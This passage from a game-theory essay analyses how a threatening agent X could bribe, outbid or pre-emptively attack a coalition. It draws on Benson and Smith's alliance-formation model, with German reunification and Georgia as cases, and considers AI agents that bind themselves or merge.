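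Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, was less sure that it had a solution even in theory. Kokotajlo agreed that fully rational agents would probably cope, but doubted that the first powerful AIs would be that rational. A later essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that an agent could avoid outside influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, though the idea might still keep a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

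Kovařík and colleagues show why an agent might prefer not to simulate another agent. In one of their games, if simulation is impossible, the potential simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1. When simulation is free, there is a second equilibrium in which the other player switches to a tougher move, knowing that the simulator will see it and adapt. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. Similarly, if a defender can read X's program, X may gain by submitting an aggressive one.

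Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. In another of their examples, two partners could earn 100 each from a joint business, and one of them chooses the password for the account that holds the profits. If the other can simulate that choice, it can steal the money, so the first partner refuses to start the business. An agent might refuse an alliance for the same reason if an inspection would show its ally how to get past its defences.

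Lin and colleagues summarise this work as showing that simulation can reduce welfare "by enabling new threats", but the examples depend on lost privacy and on one player's power to commit first. In the model, a simulator always makes its best reply to what it sees, which rules out threats it would not want to carry out. Agents that could also bind themselves to such threats might do more harm than the model allows.

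X has an advantage in a race because it can decide alone, while its victims have to agree on terms. The defenders can avoid some of this delay if each commits separately to joining any pact that meets a published standard. They would still have to agree on the standard, but they could do that before X became a threat.

### Buying one member of three

X could try to bribe one of the members instead of threatening them. Suppose A, B and C can defeat X only if all three fight, in which case each gets 10. If one deserts, the other two get −20 each by fighting or −2 each by standing aside. X offers C a share of A and B's resources, worth 14, to stay out of the war.

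If all promises are revocable, C can accept, but X can also break its word. After conquering A and B, X could turn on C, which would then get −20. C should take the offer only if it is more than 88% sure that X will keep its promise, so C's distrust of X protects A and B. Savic and Shirkey describe the same problem for rising states, whose promises of restraint are hard to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, expect the problem to be especially severe for a country about to gain overwhelming power from AI, because it could profit enormously by breaking its word.

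X can overcome this distrust if it can bind itself, for example by placing the payment with a neutral party and giving up the means to attack C. C then accepts the deal. A and B each get −20 if they fight on without C, or −2 if they learn of the deal in time.

Binding pledges among the three prevent this if they are already in force and no member can leave without the others' consent. But X could approach C before then and pay it never to sign. A and B would each gain 12 if C joined, so together they could pay it up to 24 to do so. They can match X's offer of 14 if each gives C 2, and X would have to offer more than 34 to outbid them. C has a reason to delay signing while the offers rise.

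If A, B and C have already merged with equal weights, X has no separate C to bribe. Resistance is worth 30 to the three sets of goals combined, and X's deal is worth 10 (14 − 2 − 2), so the merged agent resists. X would again have to offer more than 34, but A and B no longer have to bargain with C to keep it on their side.

| State of the coalition | If X can't bind itself | If X can bind itself |
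|---|---|---|
| Revocable promises | C refuses unless it is more than 88% sure of X; each member gets 10 | C deserts and gets 14; A and B get −20 or −2 each |
| Binding pledges in force | C can't desert; each member gets 10 | C can't desert; each member gets 10 |
| Completed merger | The merged agent resists; each set of goals gets 10 | The merged agent resists unless X offers more than 34 |

The defenders therefore do worst if X can bind itself first. The example also assumes that the defenders' pledges and merger are genuine, which the members would have to verify.

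X could offer C a merger instead of a payment. C would then have less need to trust X, because the combined agent would pursue C's goals as well as X's. After absorbing C, X would be stronger and could offer B worse terms, and A might get nothing. Members that foresee this have a reason to make a deal with X before the others do, much as depositors in a bank run try to withdraw their money first.

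The defenders can make merger offers too. In this example, they have 30 to share if they resist, which is more than X's first offer gives them. But X might value their resources enough to outbid them. Accepting an offer from X would be riskier for C if X were the stronger party and controlled the construction of the new agent.

### Striking before the alliance is complete

A coalition protects its members only once it is in force, so X has a reason to attack before then. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why states rarely do this, although a new alliance can shift the balance of power more than almost anything else. They surveyed wars between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence of wars that began as attempts to stop an alliance from forming.

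In their model, A and B try in each period to bring an alliance into force, and they succeed with probability *r*, which represents the speed of joining. A then offers X a share of whatever they are disputing, and X accepts or goes to war. War is worth *w* to X before the alliance is in force and a smaller amount, *w*′, afterwards. X values the next period at a fraction *δ* of the present one. Everyone knows all these values. War can still occur because A can't commit to treating X generously once A has an ally.

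A can prevent a war by making large concessions while the alliance is incomplete. This is possible only if

*δr*(*w* − *w*′) ≤ (1 − *δ*)(1 − *w*).

The left side is what X can expect to lose by letting the allies try again. The right side is the most that A can give X in the meantime, beyond what X could get by fighting. Allies can satisfy the condition by limiting how much power the alliance adds, which keeps *w*′ close to *w*, or by joining slowly, which keeps *r* low.

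Suppose *δ* is 0.9 and war is worth 0.5 to X before the alliance takes effect. If the alliance would reduce that to 0.3, A can keep the peace by making concessions only if *r* is at most about 28%. Above that, X attacks unless the allies succeed at the first attempt. Even when *r* is 20%, A has to give X 86% of the disputed resources in every period until the alliance is in force, and 30% afterwards.

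| Chance that the alliance takes effect before X can strike | Risk of war if the alliance cuts X's war value to 0.3 | Risk of war if it cuts X's war value to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 70% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 99% | 1% | 0% |

Benson and Smith show that allies often do better by accepting a weaker or slower alliance than by risking war. But a member that expects to do well in a war may favour a provocative pace and draw a more reluctant partner into the fighting.

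Their example of a peaceful bargain is German reunification in 1990, when about 400,000 Soviet troops were still in East Germany. Germany agreed to limit its army to 370,000 soldiers, and NATO accepted limits on its forces in the east. Soviet troops had time to withdraw, and Germany lent the Soviet Union large sums. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev then accepted a united Germany in NATO.

Georgia is their contrasting case. In April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia would become a member and promised to return to the question in December. Russia went to war with Georgia in August. In 2011 the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, said that Georgia would already have been in NATO if Russia had not acted. His statement is weak evidence of Russia's motives, since its leaders had reason to blame NATO and the conflicts over Georgia's separatist regions were much older. In 1954 China shelled islands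 held by the government in Taiwan. Many scholars consider this an attempt to block Taiwan's alliance with the United States, but the alliance went ahead.

The model may also explain why researchers disagree about whether alliances prevent wars. Some studies find that alliances deter attacks, while others find that war becomes more likely in the years around an alliance's formation. In the published version of the article, Benson and Smith (2022) conclude that defensive alliances deter attacks once they are in force, but that the expectation of a new one may provoke an attack.

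### If joining takes seconds

The value of *r* depends on how fast the members join compared with how fast X can strike. AI agents that could exchange and check pledges in seconds may therefore not belong in the bottom row of the table, where X has almost no time to react, because X may also act within seconds. The members also need time to inspect each other's programs and agree on terms, and X may notice them doing so. If these preparations lower *r* to 60%, the risk of war rises from 1% to 40%.

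A merger could be more dangerous than a pledge because it is likely to shift power further and take longer. Suppose a merger would cut X's war value to 0.1 and had an even chance of finishing before X could strike. The risk of war would be 50%. To avoid that risk through concessions, the members would have to merge so slowly that *r* was below about 14%, and keep making concessions throughout the handover.

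The members could prepare in secret and announce the pledge once it was in force. France and Russia kept their 1894 alliance secret from Germany. A secret alliance can't deter anyone, but AI agents could publish a finished pledge together with proof that it was binding. However, if X knew that its rivals would soon be able to do this, it might attack before they could. In the model, X can see every attempt to form an alliance, so the model doesn't cover this case.

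Binding commitments could also remove X's reason to strike first. In the model, X attacks because A will demand more once the alliance is in force. If A and B could bind themselves to leave X with 0.5 afterwards, X would lose nothing by waiting, however quickly they joined. The allies would give up little if X already held about half of the disputed resources. If it held much less, they would have to give X what it could have won by going to war.
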